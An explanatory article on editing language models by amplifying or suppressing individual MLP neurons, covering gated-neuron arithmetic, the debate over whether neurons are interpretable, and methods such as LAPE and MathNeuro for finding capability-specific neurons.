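# Controlling what a language model can do by amplifying or suppressing individual neurons

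## Neurons in a language model, and what turning them up or down means

Neuron editing changes what a language model can do by increasing or reducing the effect of some of its internal units, called neurons, on its calculations. A language model predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are built from a stack of similar layers, each containing thousands of neurons. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, has 14,336 neurons in each of its 32 layers, or about 459,000 in total. Researchers have found that multiplying the outputs of a small share of neurons can strengthen, weaken or redirect particular abilities, such as which language the model answers in or how readily it refuses a harmful request.

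Adjusting individual neurons is attractive because it could control a model without retraining it or affecting its other abilities. Whether a given edit achieves that depends a good deal on what "turning a neuron up" does.

### The feed-forward layer

For every token, a transformer keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream (4,096 numbers in Llama 3.1 8B). The list begins as a representation of the token itself, and each layer adds to it twice. First an attention block adds information from earlier tokens. Then a feed-forward block, or MLP (multilayer perceptron), processes each token's list separately and adds its result. The stream after a layer is therefore the stream before it, plus the attention output, plus the MLP output (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*). After the last layer, the model converts the resulting list into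 a score for every possible next token.

Neurons are the hidden units of the MLP. In the older kind of layer the calculation is

FFN(x) = max(0, xW₁) W₂

where x is the residual stream (after a rescaling step), W₁ turns it into a longer list of hidden numbers, the maximum replaces every negative number with zero, and W₂ turns the result back into a list of the original length. Each hidden number is the activation of one neuron. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tried replacing the first half of this with a product of two terms. One version, SwiGLU, is

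FFN(x) = (Swish(xW) ⊗ xV) W₂

where ⊗ means multiplying the two lists entry by entry. There are now three matrices where there were two, so Shazeer cut the number of hidden units by a third to keep the comparison fair. The new layers still predicted held-out text better. Shazeer had no explanation for this and credited "divine benevolence". SwiGLU has since become standard in open models, among them Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2, according to *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026).

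It is easier to see what an edit does if one takes a single neuron at a time, as Gerstner and Schütze (2026), in *GLUScope*, do. A SwiGLU neuron has three vectors of its own: a gate vector g, an input vector u and an output vector v. Then

activation = Swish(g · x) × (u · x)

contribution to the residual stream = activation × v

The dot product g · x is a number that is large when x points in much the same direction as g. Swish(z) is z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), which is close to z when z is large and positive and close to zero when z is very negative. In between, it dips slightly below zero, to a minimum of about −0.28.

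Suppose that g · x is 2 and u · x is 1.7. Swish(2) is about 1.76, so the activation is about 3. A real output vector has thousands of entries, but suppose this neuron's has only two, (0.5, −0.2). The neuron then adds (1.5, −0.6) to the residual stream. If we multiply the activation by 2, the neuron adds (3, −1.2), and if we multiply it by 0, the neuron adds nothing. This multiplier is called the scaling coefficient. A coefficient above 1 amplifies the neuron, and one below 1 suppresses it.

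### Why an activation can be negative

The maximum in the older layer rules out negative activations, but a gated neuron can have them. If u · x in the example were −1.7, the activation would be about −3 and the neuron would subtract its output vector, contributing (−1.5, 0.6). Gerstner and Schütze (2025) point out in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* that strong activations of either sign occur, so one neuron can add a direction in one context and remove it in another. Weaker activations of either sign also occur because Swish dips slightly below zero for negative inputs. If g · x were −1 and u · x were −1.7, two negative factors would multiply to give an activation of about +0.46.

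Amplifying a neuron does not always amplify the concept associated with it. Gerstner and Schütze examined a neuron in the last layer of the open model OLMo-7B. The neuron's output vector corresponds closely to the word "again". On 67.7% of the tokens in their sample, the gate term was positive and the input term negative, so the neuron made "again" less likely. The activations that made sense to a human reader were among the 17.34% of cases in which both terms were negative. The strongest of those often fell where "again" was a plausible next word, for instance after "once". Doubling this neuron's activation should therefore make "again" less likely on most tokens and more likely on a minority.

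The sign of an activation also has no meaning by itself. Flipping the signs of both u and v reverses the sign of every activation but leaves the neuron's effect on the rest of the model unchanged.

An experiment in *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* suggests that the small negative values of functions like Swish matter for grammar, and are not just a harmless by-product of smooth training. Zeroing only the negative inputs to the activation function in a small set of neurons substantially raised perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) and sharply lowered scores on grammar tests. A control edit to many more neurons, matched for its effect on perplexity, left grammar largely intact.

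### Scaling, setting and adding

There are three common ways to intervene on a neuron. Scaling multiplies its activation by a coefficient. Setting, or clamping, replaces the activation with a fixed number regardless of context. Adding puts a multiple of the neuron's output vector directly into the residual stream, which is equivalent to adding a constant to the activation if done at the neuron's own layer.

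The differences show up when the same edit meets different starting activations:

| Edit | Activation was 3 | Activation was 0 | Activation was −3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale by 2 | 6 | 0 | −6 |
| Set to 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Add 3 output vectors | 6 | 3 | 0 |

Scaling amplifies or reduces a neuron's existing activation, so it cannot switch on a neuron whose activation is zero. Gated neurons are seldom at exactly zero, but multiplying an activation of 0.01 by 3 still has little effect. If a capability fails because the relevant neurons do not respond to a prompt, scaling them will do little, but setting their activations to a fixed value or adding a constant might work. Setting stops a neuron from responding to context, while adding keeps the variation from token to token and shifts every activation by the same amount.

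Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025), in *Language Arithmetics*, compared these options. They took neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that respond mainly to text in one language, and tried to make the model answer six simple questions in a different language from the one they were asked in. To activate the target language, they either added each neuron's average activation for that language to its current activation or replaced the current activation with a fixed value. They also tried DiffMean, a widely used method that steers with a difference between averages of the model's internal activity. When they used the top 5% of language neurons and also shut down the language of the question, the model answered in the right language in 55.4% of cases with adding, 51.2% with DiffMean and 42.8% with replacement. Without the shutdown, these rates fell to 43.3%, 37.5% and 32.8%.

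The researchers think adding works better because it disturbs the model's internal representations less. That is plausible, but the success rate measures only which language the model answered in, not whether the answers were good.

Researchers also set a neuron's activation to zero, or to its average over some body of text, to find out what depends on that neuron. This standard method is called ablation. If the model loses an ability when they ablate a neuron, the neuron contributed to that ability, at least in that setting. Using zero is simpler but may put the model in a state that never occurs in ordinary use, so Arora and colleagues use averages for their main tests and zeros as a check.

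The immediate effect of scaling a neuron's activation is predictable. *H-Neurons* (2025), which uses coefficients from 0 to 3, derives that a neuron's share of the residual stream grows in proportion to the coefficient, as long as that share is tiny compared with the whole. Doubling an activation does not necessarily double a behaviour, though. Every later layer takes the altered stream as input and applies nonlinear functions such as Swish, so other neurons' activations change too, some in ways nobody intended.

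### Temporary and permanent edits

A researcher can make any of these changes while the model runs, with a few lines of code that intercept the activations. The weights don't change, so removing the code restores the original model. A temporary edit can also apply to only some tokens. When the model is scoring existing text, *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026) applies the scaling only to tokens that display the behaviour. During generation, it applies the scaling to every new token.

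The alternative is to change the weights. This is easy for scaling. A neuron's contribution is its activation times its output vector, so doubling the output vector has the same effect as doubling the activation. *CANS* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives every feed-forward neuron its own coefficient and multiplies the coefficients into the matrix that holds the output vectors. The edited model runs as fast as the original, and every copy of it includes the edit. Dividing by the coefficients undoes the change, except where a coefficient was 0, in which case restoring the neuron requires a saved copy of the old weights. Setting and adding can also be made permanent, but they require a constant term in the layer's output, which many current models do not have.

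### Neighbouring techniques

A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to the residual stream to change the model's behaviour, without selecting any neurons. They usually compute it from examples, such as by subtracting the model's average internal state on one set of texts from its average on another. Adding a neuron's output vector is a special case of steering in which the direction comes from the model's weights.

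A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to re-express a model's activations as a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Editing one feature changes many neurons at once. Much of the field moved to such features because single neurons seemed polysemantic, meaning that they responded to several unrelated things. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) partly dispute this view in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*.

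Ordinary fine-tuning continues the model's training on new examples, and the training procedure determines which weights change. It typically changes a great many weights slightly, and needs more computation than adjusting a handful of coefficients.

### A warning about the word

Papers differ in what they call a neuron. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) notes that the term can refer to a single dimension of any activation in a network, but its experiments use the MLP's hidden units, as does most of the work described below. Some researchers also include units in the attention blocks. *SafeNexus* (2026) defines a neuron as one row of the input matrix or of the gate matrix, so a single SwiGLU unit counts as two neurons.

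The difference affects results as well as counts. Doubling a unit's input vector doubles its activation, but doubling its gate vector does not, because Swish is not linear. In the example above, Swish would go from 1.76 to 3.93, which is more than double. At a gate value of −1, it would go from −0.27 to −0.24, and the activation would shrink. Other methods edit single weights, the individual entries in a matrix. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B has 12,288 weights, so "0.1% of neurons" and "0.1% of weights" describe different operations.

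### Two early results

The idea that one unit might control something recognisable predates transformer language models. At OpenAI, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a recurrent network, an older design, to predict the next byte of text in 82 million Amazon product reviews. One of its 4,096 units learned to track sentiment, even though the training did not use labels marking reviews as favourable or unfavourable. A threshold on that unit alone classified 92.30% of IMDB film reviews correctly, against 92.88% for a classifier using all 4,096 units. Fixing the unit at +1 while the network wrote new reviews made them favourable, and fixing it at −1 made them unfavourable, though the unfavourable ones sometimes contained positive sentences.

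The same study also trained a classifier with access to all the network's units, not just the famous one. On a standard set of film-review sentences, it needed only about a dozen labelled examples to match some earlier systems, and a few hundred to beat all of them. The advantage was smaller outside product and film reviews. On Yelp reviews of businesses, accuracy improved only slowly after about ten labelled examples.

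In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) applied the idea to facts in BERT, a transformer that fills in blanks in sentences and has 3,072 neurons in each of its 12 layers. For each fact, such as Dublin being the capital of Ireland, they used an attribution method to pick out about four neurons. Setting these neurons' activations to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29.03% on average, and doubling them raised it by 31.17%. These changes are relative, so a probability of 0.50 would fall to about 0.35, which weakens the fact without removing it. Changing neurons chosen only for being highly active had almost no effect.

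They also made permanent edits. When they rewrote the output vectors of a fact's neurons, BERT gave the new answer they had chosen in 34.4% of attempts, compared with none when they rewrote random neurons. In another test, they zeroed the output vectors of 20 neurons associated with people's places of birth. Perplexity on that relation roughly doubled, from 1,450 to 2,996, while on other relations it rose by 1.1%. The same procedure was less selective for work locations, where perplexity rose by 141.2% on the target and by 10.1% on everything else they measured.

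## Whether single neurons are the right thing to edit

Dai and colleagues' edit to birthplace neurons barely affected BERT's other knowledge, but the same edit to work-location neurons noticeably damaged it. The neurons themselves may partly explain the difference. Scaling a neuron scales everything it contributes, so an edit can be selective only if the neuron does little besides the job being edited. Until recently, most researchers in interpretability (the study of how these models work internally) thought few neurons met this condition.

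### The case against neurons

The best-known example of a neuron that responds to unrelated things is in Inception v1, an image-recognition network, where one neuron responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Anthropic (2023) cited that neuron in arguing that neurons are not "a natural unit for human understanding". Language models seemed even harder to interpret. Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), which disputes this view, describes two results from 2023. In Anthropic's study of a one-layer model, the rater could form no hypothesis about the median neuron. A project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

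The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature here is a property of the input, such as being written in French. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) discusses the smallest case, in which the network stores two features in one number, h. Suppose it stores the first feature as a positive value and the second as a negative one. Later layers can then recover the first as max(0, h) and the second as max(0, −h). Both readings are exact if only one feature is present, but if both are present with a value of 1, they cancel out and both readings are zero. The arrangement works well as long as the features are rare enough that they seldom occur together. With more features and more dimensions, the overlaps are partial, so a reading of one feature also picks up a little of the others,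 which researchers call interference.

If neurons work like h, editing them is imprecise. Doubling h strengthens whichever of its two features is present, and no single scaling coefficient strengthens one without also strengthening the other.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) lists two more observations that turned researchers away from neurons. First, the representation of a concept seems to change from layer to layer. If so, two neurons with similar output vectors in different layers might do different things, and it would be hard to assemble a group of neurons for one ability or to predict how later layers will use an added vector. Second, recalling a fact seems to involve many neurons. Removing the fact would then require changing all of them, and the side effects would add up if each neuron also helps recall other facts.

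Researchers turned from neurons to the features of sparse autoencoders, hoping that each feature has one meaning. Transcoders use the same kind of features to approximate how an MLP layer transforms its input. An editor can then change a feature instead of a neuron. But the features belong to a second network, and it is hard to be sure that the original model uses them. Shi and colleagues report that sparse autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several standard tests.

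The argument from polysemantic neurons to superposition is also weaker than it first seemed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls superposition in large language models a hypothesis, not an established fact. A network could give every feature its own direction, with no overlap, and still have polysemantic neurons if those directions did not line up with the neurons. Shi and colleagues add that polysemantic units appear even in models with spare capacity, and that nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a trained model. Whatever the cause, a neuron that responds to several features is a poor target for editing.

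Compression can produce neurons that mix together many simpler ones. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a small five-layer model on children's stories, with only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each layer active at a time. Its neurons were easy to describe. Given a description of a neuron, a language model could tell whether that neuron was active on new text 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for neurons in an ordinary model with equally good predictions and 50% for guessing. Editing the neurons also had sensible effects. Given a prompt about a hungry character, forcing a hunger neuron to a strongly negative value made "eat" much less likely and unrelated verbs such as "spin" and "wonder" more likely. Korznikov and colleagues then trained an ordinary dense MLP to imitate the sparse one, and each dense neuron ended up mixing about 150 sparse ones. The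 experiment doesn't show how far ordinary training, which has no sparse original to compress, produces the same mixing.

### Cammarata's argument

Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped to produce the early evidence for superposition while at OpenAI. Cammarata's essay argues that researchers, Cammarata included, misread that evidence. As *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports, the essay claims that the neuron for cats and cars responded to a V shape they share, and that the deeper layers of Inception v1 were messy because of flaws in its architecture. When Cammarata retrained the network with ordinary architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer became easy to interpret, up from almost none.

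The main estimate for language models is based on preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. Each neuron has two "poles", one for positive activation and one for negative. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main function, another 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

Cammarata thinks much of what looks like mixing is a neuron spreading from one idea to neighbouring ones during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". A neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. These connections make sense, but they still cause side effects when the neuron is edited. Suppressing the Titanic neuron to remove knowledge of that shipwreck would also affect some knowledge of steam engines.

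The essay acknowledges that the 90% figure depends on what counts as a single job and how weak an activation one includes. The figure also counts poles, the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activation, rather than whole neurons. A neuron with one clear job at each pole may therefore have two different jobs, and an ordinary scaling coefficient changes both at once. Code that runs alongside the model can avoid this by scaling only activations of one sign, but multiplying the neuron's output vector in the weights always affects both.

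Chris Potts of Stanford University said the essay was little more than a hunch, according to the same news report. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that less than 0.01% of what goes on inside leading models is understood. This is compatible with Cammarata's figures, since one can know what most parts of a machine do without knowing how they work together. A more direct problem is that people are good at finding patterns. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment by Bolukbasi and colleagues in which the texts that most strongly activated random directions looked coherent about as often as those that most strongly activated real neurons. Coherent-looking examples are therefore weak evidence, and the case for neurons needs tests that could prove it wrong.

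### What Goodfire measured

Tigges and colleagues, Cammarata's co-workers at Goodfire, ran several such tests on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Each layer of this mixture-of-experts model contains many small MLPs, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. The chosen experts in each layer have 4,096 neurons in total. For every token, the researchers kept the 320 neurons with the strongest activations and set the other 92.2% to zero. The model's loss, a measure of how far off its predictions are, rose by only 2.9%.

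This does not mean that the model could do without 92.2% of its neurons, because the choice of 320 changes from token to token, and a neuron that is idle in a recipe may be essential in a legal contract. The test also left untouched a shared expert that processes every token. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply to Goodfire, calculates that including the shared expert's neurons raises the share of active neurons kept under the same rule from 7.8% to about 18%. Ranking all the neurons together lowers the share needed to 12%. Loss is also an average over a lot of text, so a 2.9% rise could hide a larger drop in an ability that the text seldom requires.

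Goodfire's result suggests that someone suppressing a neuron can focus mainly on its strong activations, because removing the weak ones does little harm. The result is weaker evidence about amplification, because Goodfire tested only removal and amplification can change weak activations by more. Setting an activation of 0.1 to zero lowers it by 0.1, while multiplying it by 3 raises it by 0.2.

The second set of tests checked whether short descriptions capture what neurons do. AI agents ran experiments on each neuron and wrote a description of it. A judge model then read the description and predicted whether the neuron would fire in a given passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text, which is a fairly easy comparison. A description mentioning only Colorado would distinguish passages about Colorado from most random text, but might not distinguish them from passages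 about Utah. The comparison can also miss a neuron's rare responses. Goodfire gives the example of a Colorado neuron that occasionally responds to tornadoes, and random text would seldom reveal that a description had left tornadoes out.

In a harder test, a model simulated a neuron's activation on each token from the description alone. The researchers removed the neuron from its original model, which made that model's predictions worse, and then put the simulated activations in its place. In the range of strong activations, this reversed 73% of the recoverable damage. The agents also wrote texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens, which they could not have done if they had merely seen patterns in noise.

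Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are polysemantic. They found that most neurons have either a single role or one role that dominates the neuron's effect on the model, and that the rest have a few roles. Strong activations matter most and are the easiest to describe.

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found a similar divide in open dense models, which have no separate experts and use every neuron on every token. They used an automated test of how well a judge can tell texts that activate one unit from texts that activate another. Neurons did about as well as transcoder features on the strongest activations, but noticeably worse on samples from the whole range. They also found that many transcoder features are copies of single neurons. In the later layers of the Gemma models, these copies accounted for more than half of all feature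 activity. But a copy was typically active only about a third as often as the original neuron, so training had kept only part of the neuron's range.

### What a neuron adds to the output

Most earlier researchers studied which inputs activate a neuron, whereas Shone and Dunlap studied what the neuron adds when it is active. In one of their examples, neuron 2,760 in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct makes the word "John" more likely both in a prompt about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and in a prompt about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron's inputs seem unrelated, but it promotes the same word in both cases. The automated description of when this neuron activates does not mention "John".

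In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This does not rule out a neuron contributing different concepts on different occasions.

Suppressing the John neuron should make the model less likely to output "John". If the aim was to remove knowledge of a hacking tool, though, the model would still have other knowledge of the tool, and it would also be a little worse at naming the evangelist. Amplifying the neuron requires attention to sign, because it promotes "John" through negative activations. Multiplying its activation by 2 strengthens the effect, but setting the activation to a large positive number would do the opposite.

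Shone and Dunlap tested the second old objection by moving neurons' outputs to other layers, and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of the model. This is useful for editing because it suggests that an editor can group neurons from different layers by what their outputs mean, and that adding an output vector a few layers earlier or later will have a similar effect. Their companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), therefore treats a neuron as a "context-gated steering vector".

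The old objection partly holds for facts, since making the model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. Shone and Dunlap add that these neurons generally stand for concepts related to the fact, so a person can read how the model arrives at it. This makes the neurons easier to find and check, but it doesn't mean they serve only that fact. For instance, an edit large enough to remove one fact about a city may well have to change neurons that other facts about the same city depend on.

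### How many neurons each token needs

In late November 2026, a group posting as Inneratom-ai used Goodfire's test to check whether its result holds for other models. The group allowed loss to rise by at most 2.9% and measured how many neurons a model had to keep for each token to stay within that limit. It tested 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters, of which 17 were dense and 6 were mixture-of-experts models.

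In all four families of dense models, the share of neurons needed falls as models grow. In Google's Gemma 3 family it drops from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the largest Gemma 3 model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number needed for each token rises about twentyfold. The other families show the same pattern less steeply:

| Family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
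| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

Part of the rise may come from the measure itself. Larger models start with a lower loss, so 2.9% of that loss is a smaller allowance in absolute terms. This seems unlikely to explain a twentyfold increase.

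The group also questions how much Goodfire's choice of model shaped its result. In two mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked unusually selective only on the tokens that the router sent them. When the group sorted the same tokens with a generic clustering method, the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of the apparent selectivity therefore came from sorting the tokens. The group has not yet run this check on Goodfire's model. The source of the selectivity matters less for editing than for a theory of neurons, because a neuron inside an expert does nothing on tokens routed elsewhere, so an edit to it applies only to that expert's tokens.

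### Why both sides can be right

Researchers at Goodfire and Anthropic ask whether one can say what a neuron does, while Inneratom-ai asks how many neurons take part in a prediction. These questions are separate, because a model could have 286,000 active neurons that each have a clear job. The title of Inneratom-ai's post therefore goes further than its evidence. The group has not yet tested Cammarata's claim that 90% of poles have one main job, but it says it will do so next.

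A single ability may require fewer neurons than the 286,000 required for a prediction. Predicting a word draws on grammar, spelling, topic and style together, and an editor may care about only one of these. Arora and colleagues found that neurons describe how a model performs particular tasks about as sparsely as sparse autoencoder features do. Still, the rising count is a reason not to expect too much from any one neuron in a large model. If hundreds of thousands of others contribute to the same prediction, changing one may have little effect, and changing enough of them to matter creates more chances for side effects.

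Superposition can also exist without making individual neurons unreadable. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects this kind of compression in the residual stream but not among neurons, partly because it is much more necessary there and partly because having it everywhere would create too much interference. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, 459,000 neurons write to a stream of 4,096 numbers. At most 4,096 directions in that stream can be at right angles to one another, so most neurons' output vectors must overlap with others at least slightly. Even if a neuron has one clear job, doubling its output also slightly changes what later layers read along the overlapping directions, so the edit can have side effects.

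### How narrow the target is

How well neurons work as targets also depends on how specific the intended change is. Feucht and colleagues traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in one layer. When Shabalin and Piotrowski later removed the contributions of the transcoder features that match these neurons, accuracy on addition fell from 94.3% to 30.6%. Addition thus relies on a small, identifiable set of neurons, but we can't tell from accuracy on addition whether those neurons do anything else.

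Narrower concepts are harder to edit through single neurons. The researchers looked for units that respond to particular two-word phrases. In 75.6% of cases, the best transcoder feature responded most strongly to a text containing the phrase. For neurons in dense models, the figure was close to zero. They also asked Gemma 3 4B to translate the Russian word for "red" and found no neuron for red in the layer they examined. Instead, three neurons with other functions were active together, so scaling any one of them would change more than redness. The transcoder isolated the colour by combining two to four neurons at a time. For such concepts, it would be better to change the neurons only when they are active together, or to use the combined feature, though Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure how far the original model represents such features.

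The size of the unit may matter as much as its kind. Neurons in Gemma 4 26B A4B, a mixture-of-experts model with many more neurons, matched the two-word phrases in 20.1% of cases. That fits an old prediction that models that run only some of their neurons on each token would need less superposition, although Shi and colleagues found no direct test of it.

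## Finding the neurons behind a capability

To edit a capability, researchers first have to find the neurons behind it among hundreds of thousands. The most direct way is to ablate each neuron in turn and see how the output changes. For Llama 3.1 8B, that would take about 459,000 runs for a single prompt, or nearly 13 hours at ten runs a second.

Researchers therefore rely on faster methods. Some find neurons that are unusually active during a task, and others estimate how much each neuron affects the answer. Neither measurement is quite enough to choose which neurons to edit, because a very active neuron may have no effect on the answer, and a neuron with a large effect may be just as important for everything else the model does.

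### Comparing average activations

The simplest method is to run the model on two sets of text and subtract:

difference = average activation on task text − average activation on neutral text

In *Selective Neuron Amplification*, Akhtar, Pahwa and Arora (2026) used this rule on GPT-2, a small early model from OpenAI. Their task text included sums such as 847 + 293, and their neutral text was simple descriptive sentences. They then amplified the 3 to 25 neurons that had the largest positive differences in a layer. The method needs only the two sets of text, not gradients or correct answers.

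The choice of neutral text largely determines which neurons the method finds. Unlike a descriptive sentence, a sum has digits, a plus sign and the form of a question, so a neuron that responds to any of these will score highly even if it plays no part in adding. Neutral text with the same format, such as questions that contain numbers but need no arithmetic, would remove some of these false positives.

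The rule also misses neurons that work through negative activations. If a gated neuron averages −3 on the task and 0 on neutral text, its difference is −3, which puts it at the bottom of the ranking. Sorting by the absolute value of the difference would fix this.

Even with well-matched text, a large difference in a neuron's activation shows only a correlation. When Akhtar and colleagues amplified 15 of their arithmetic neurons, the model's fluency in poetry fell by 8 to 12 percentage points. The model may also use some of those neurons for poetry, which comparing sums with descriptive sentences cannot rule out, or the edit may have disturbed later layers. It is also unclear which units they changed. They describe the 4,096 hidden neurons in each layer of GPT-2 Medium, but they applied the scaling at the "feed-forward output", which could mean the 1,024 numbers that the layer adds to the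 residual stream.

### Counting how often a neuron is active

Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, looked for neurons that are active in one language and quiet in others. Their score, language activation probability entropy (LAPE), uses how often a neuron is active and ignores how strongly. For each language k, they calculate

p(k) = share of tokens in language k on which the neuron is active

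p′(k) = p(k) divided by the sum of the neuron's p values for all languages

LAPE = −Σ p′(k) log p′(k)

The last line is the entropy of the neuron's activity, which is high when the activity is spread evenly over the languages and low when it is concentrated in a few. Four invented neurons show how the score behaves:

| Neuron | English | French | Spanish | LAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active in every language | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.10 |
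| Active in French | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.51 |
| Almost never active | 0.0005 | 0.006 | 0.0005 | 0.51 |
| Active in French and Spanish | 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.74 |

Tang and colleagues keep the neurons with the lowest 1% of scores. The almost inactive neuron scores as low as the French one, so they add a second condition that, for at least one language, the neuron's probability must be in the top 5% of all the probabilities they measured. In LLaMA-2 70B, an older Meta model, the neuron had to be active on more than 51.5% of tokens in that language.

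They used 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text for each of seven languages, but much less may be enough. Rahmanisa, Andrylie and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons*, used about 30,000 words for each of 18 languages. They set the selected neurons to activations recorded on text in a target language. Counting any increase, however small, this made an answer in that language more likely, relative to the same answer in the original language, in over 90% of cases on average.

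How often a neuron is active seems to be a better guide to its language than its average activation. When Tang and colleagues zeroed the neurons chosen by LAPE, which scores neurons by how often they are active in each language, perplexity rose mainly in the targeted language. A version of the score based on average activations was less selective. For example, zeroing the neurons it chose for Indonesian also damaged the model's Spanish.

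LAPE can fail to separate related languages. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) points out that a neuron shared by several languages can still count as specific to each of them if its score is low enough, as might happen with the last neuron in the table. The effect appears in Tang and colleagues' own results, where GPT-4 graded LLaMA-2 70B's answers from 1 to 10. Zeroing the Spanish neurons lowered the grade for Spanish from 3.51 to 2.01 and for French from 4.19 to 2.57. Zeroing the French neurons instead lowered the French grade only slightly more, to 2.50.

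A neuron may also track something that merely accompanies a language. In *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) applied LAPE to the same sentences in their usual script and in Latin letters. Of the neurons selected for either version, typically fewer than 30% were selected for both, even though the language was the same. The romanised text did not share neurons with English either. Shuffling the words in each sentence, which destroys the grammar, changed the selection much less. Amplifying a model's "Hindi neurons" may therefore mostly amplify neurons for the Devanagari script.

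LAPE has two further limits that matter outside the study of human languages. First, *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025) applies LAPE to programming languages and describes it as "highly dependent on hyperparameter thresholds", meaning cut-offs such as the 1% and 5% above. Second, in a gated layer, Tang and colleagues count a neuron as active whenever its gate term is positive. A neuron with a gate value of 2 counts as active whether its activation is +3 or −3, so LAPE does not show whether amplifying the neuron would add or subtract its output vector.

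### Removing what general text also uses

LAPE consistently failed to find neurons specific to maths when *Math Neurosurgery* (Christ, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) tested it on maths problems, general-knowledge questions and reading-comprehension passages. Perhaps neurons switch on and off less cleanly between subjects than between languages.

Their alternative, MathNeuro, starts from Wanda, a method for shrinking models by deleting their least important weights. Wanda gives each weight the score

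score = |W| × ‖X‖

where W is the weight and ‖X‖ is the overall size of the number it multiplies, measured across all the tokens in a text. A weight of −0.8 on an input of size 5 scores 4, while a weight of 0.1 on an input of size 60 scores 6. A small weight can thus matter more than a large one if its input is more active.

MathNeuro calculates this score for every weight in the MLP and attention blocks, once on maths problems and once on general text, adding up the scores over the samples. In each layer it takes the top K% of weights for maths and removes any that are also in the top K% for general text. Suppose a layer has four weights and K is 50:

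| Weight | Score on maths | Score on general text |
|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 3 |
| B | 8 | 9 |
| C | 4 | 7 |
| D | 2 | 1 |

Neurons A and B rank highest for maths, and B and C rank highest for general text, so the method keeps only A. B is also important for maths, but editing it would probably damage other abilities.

This subtraction is the main advance over Wanda. When Christ and colleagues skipped it and deleted the weights with the highest maths scores, they destroyed the models' general abilities as well as their maths. Including the subtraction limited the damage mainly to maths.

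The hard cut-off can produce odd results, however. If C scored 2 on general text instead of 7, A would move into the top half for general text and the method would keep nothing, even though A's scores had not changed. The results also depend on the choice of general text. Weights that respond to digits or to the format of a word problem will look specific to maths if the general text has few digits and no word problems.

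MathNeuro is also based on correlation. A weight has the same size whatever the text, so the difference between its two scores comes from how active its input is. A weight scores three times as high on maths as on general text if its input is three times as active there. The method does not test whether that activity helps the model reach the right answer.

Selecting the weights takes little data. With 100 maths problems and 100 general examples, the weights selected from two random draws overlapped by about 95% or more. The selection is therefore stable, but every draw could contain the same misleading patterns. Christ and colleagues found that even one maths problem and one general example gave useful results, although deleting the selected weights then did more damage to general knowledge.

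MathNeuro selects individual weights rather than whole neurons. In the matrix that holds the output vectors, the input X is a neuron's activation and each weight is one entry in its output vector. The method may select only some entries of a vector, and scaling those changes the vector's direction as well as its length. To select whole neurons, one could multiply the size of each neuron's activation by the length of its output vector and then apply the same subtraction.

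### Estimating each neuron's effect with gradients

Gradients bring the selection closer to cause and effect. The gradient of an output with respect to an activation is the rate at which the output changes when the activation changes slightly. One backward pass, the same calculation that training uses, gives this rate for every neuron at once. Multiplying it by a change in the activation gives an estimate of what that change would do:

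attribution = (v − v′) × gradient

Here v is the neuron's activation on the prompt, and v′ is its activation on a comparison prompt, or zero if there is none. The output is a single number, such as the model's score for the right answer minus its score for a wrong one.

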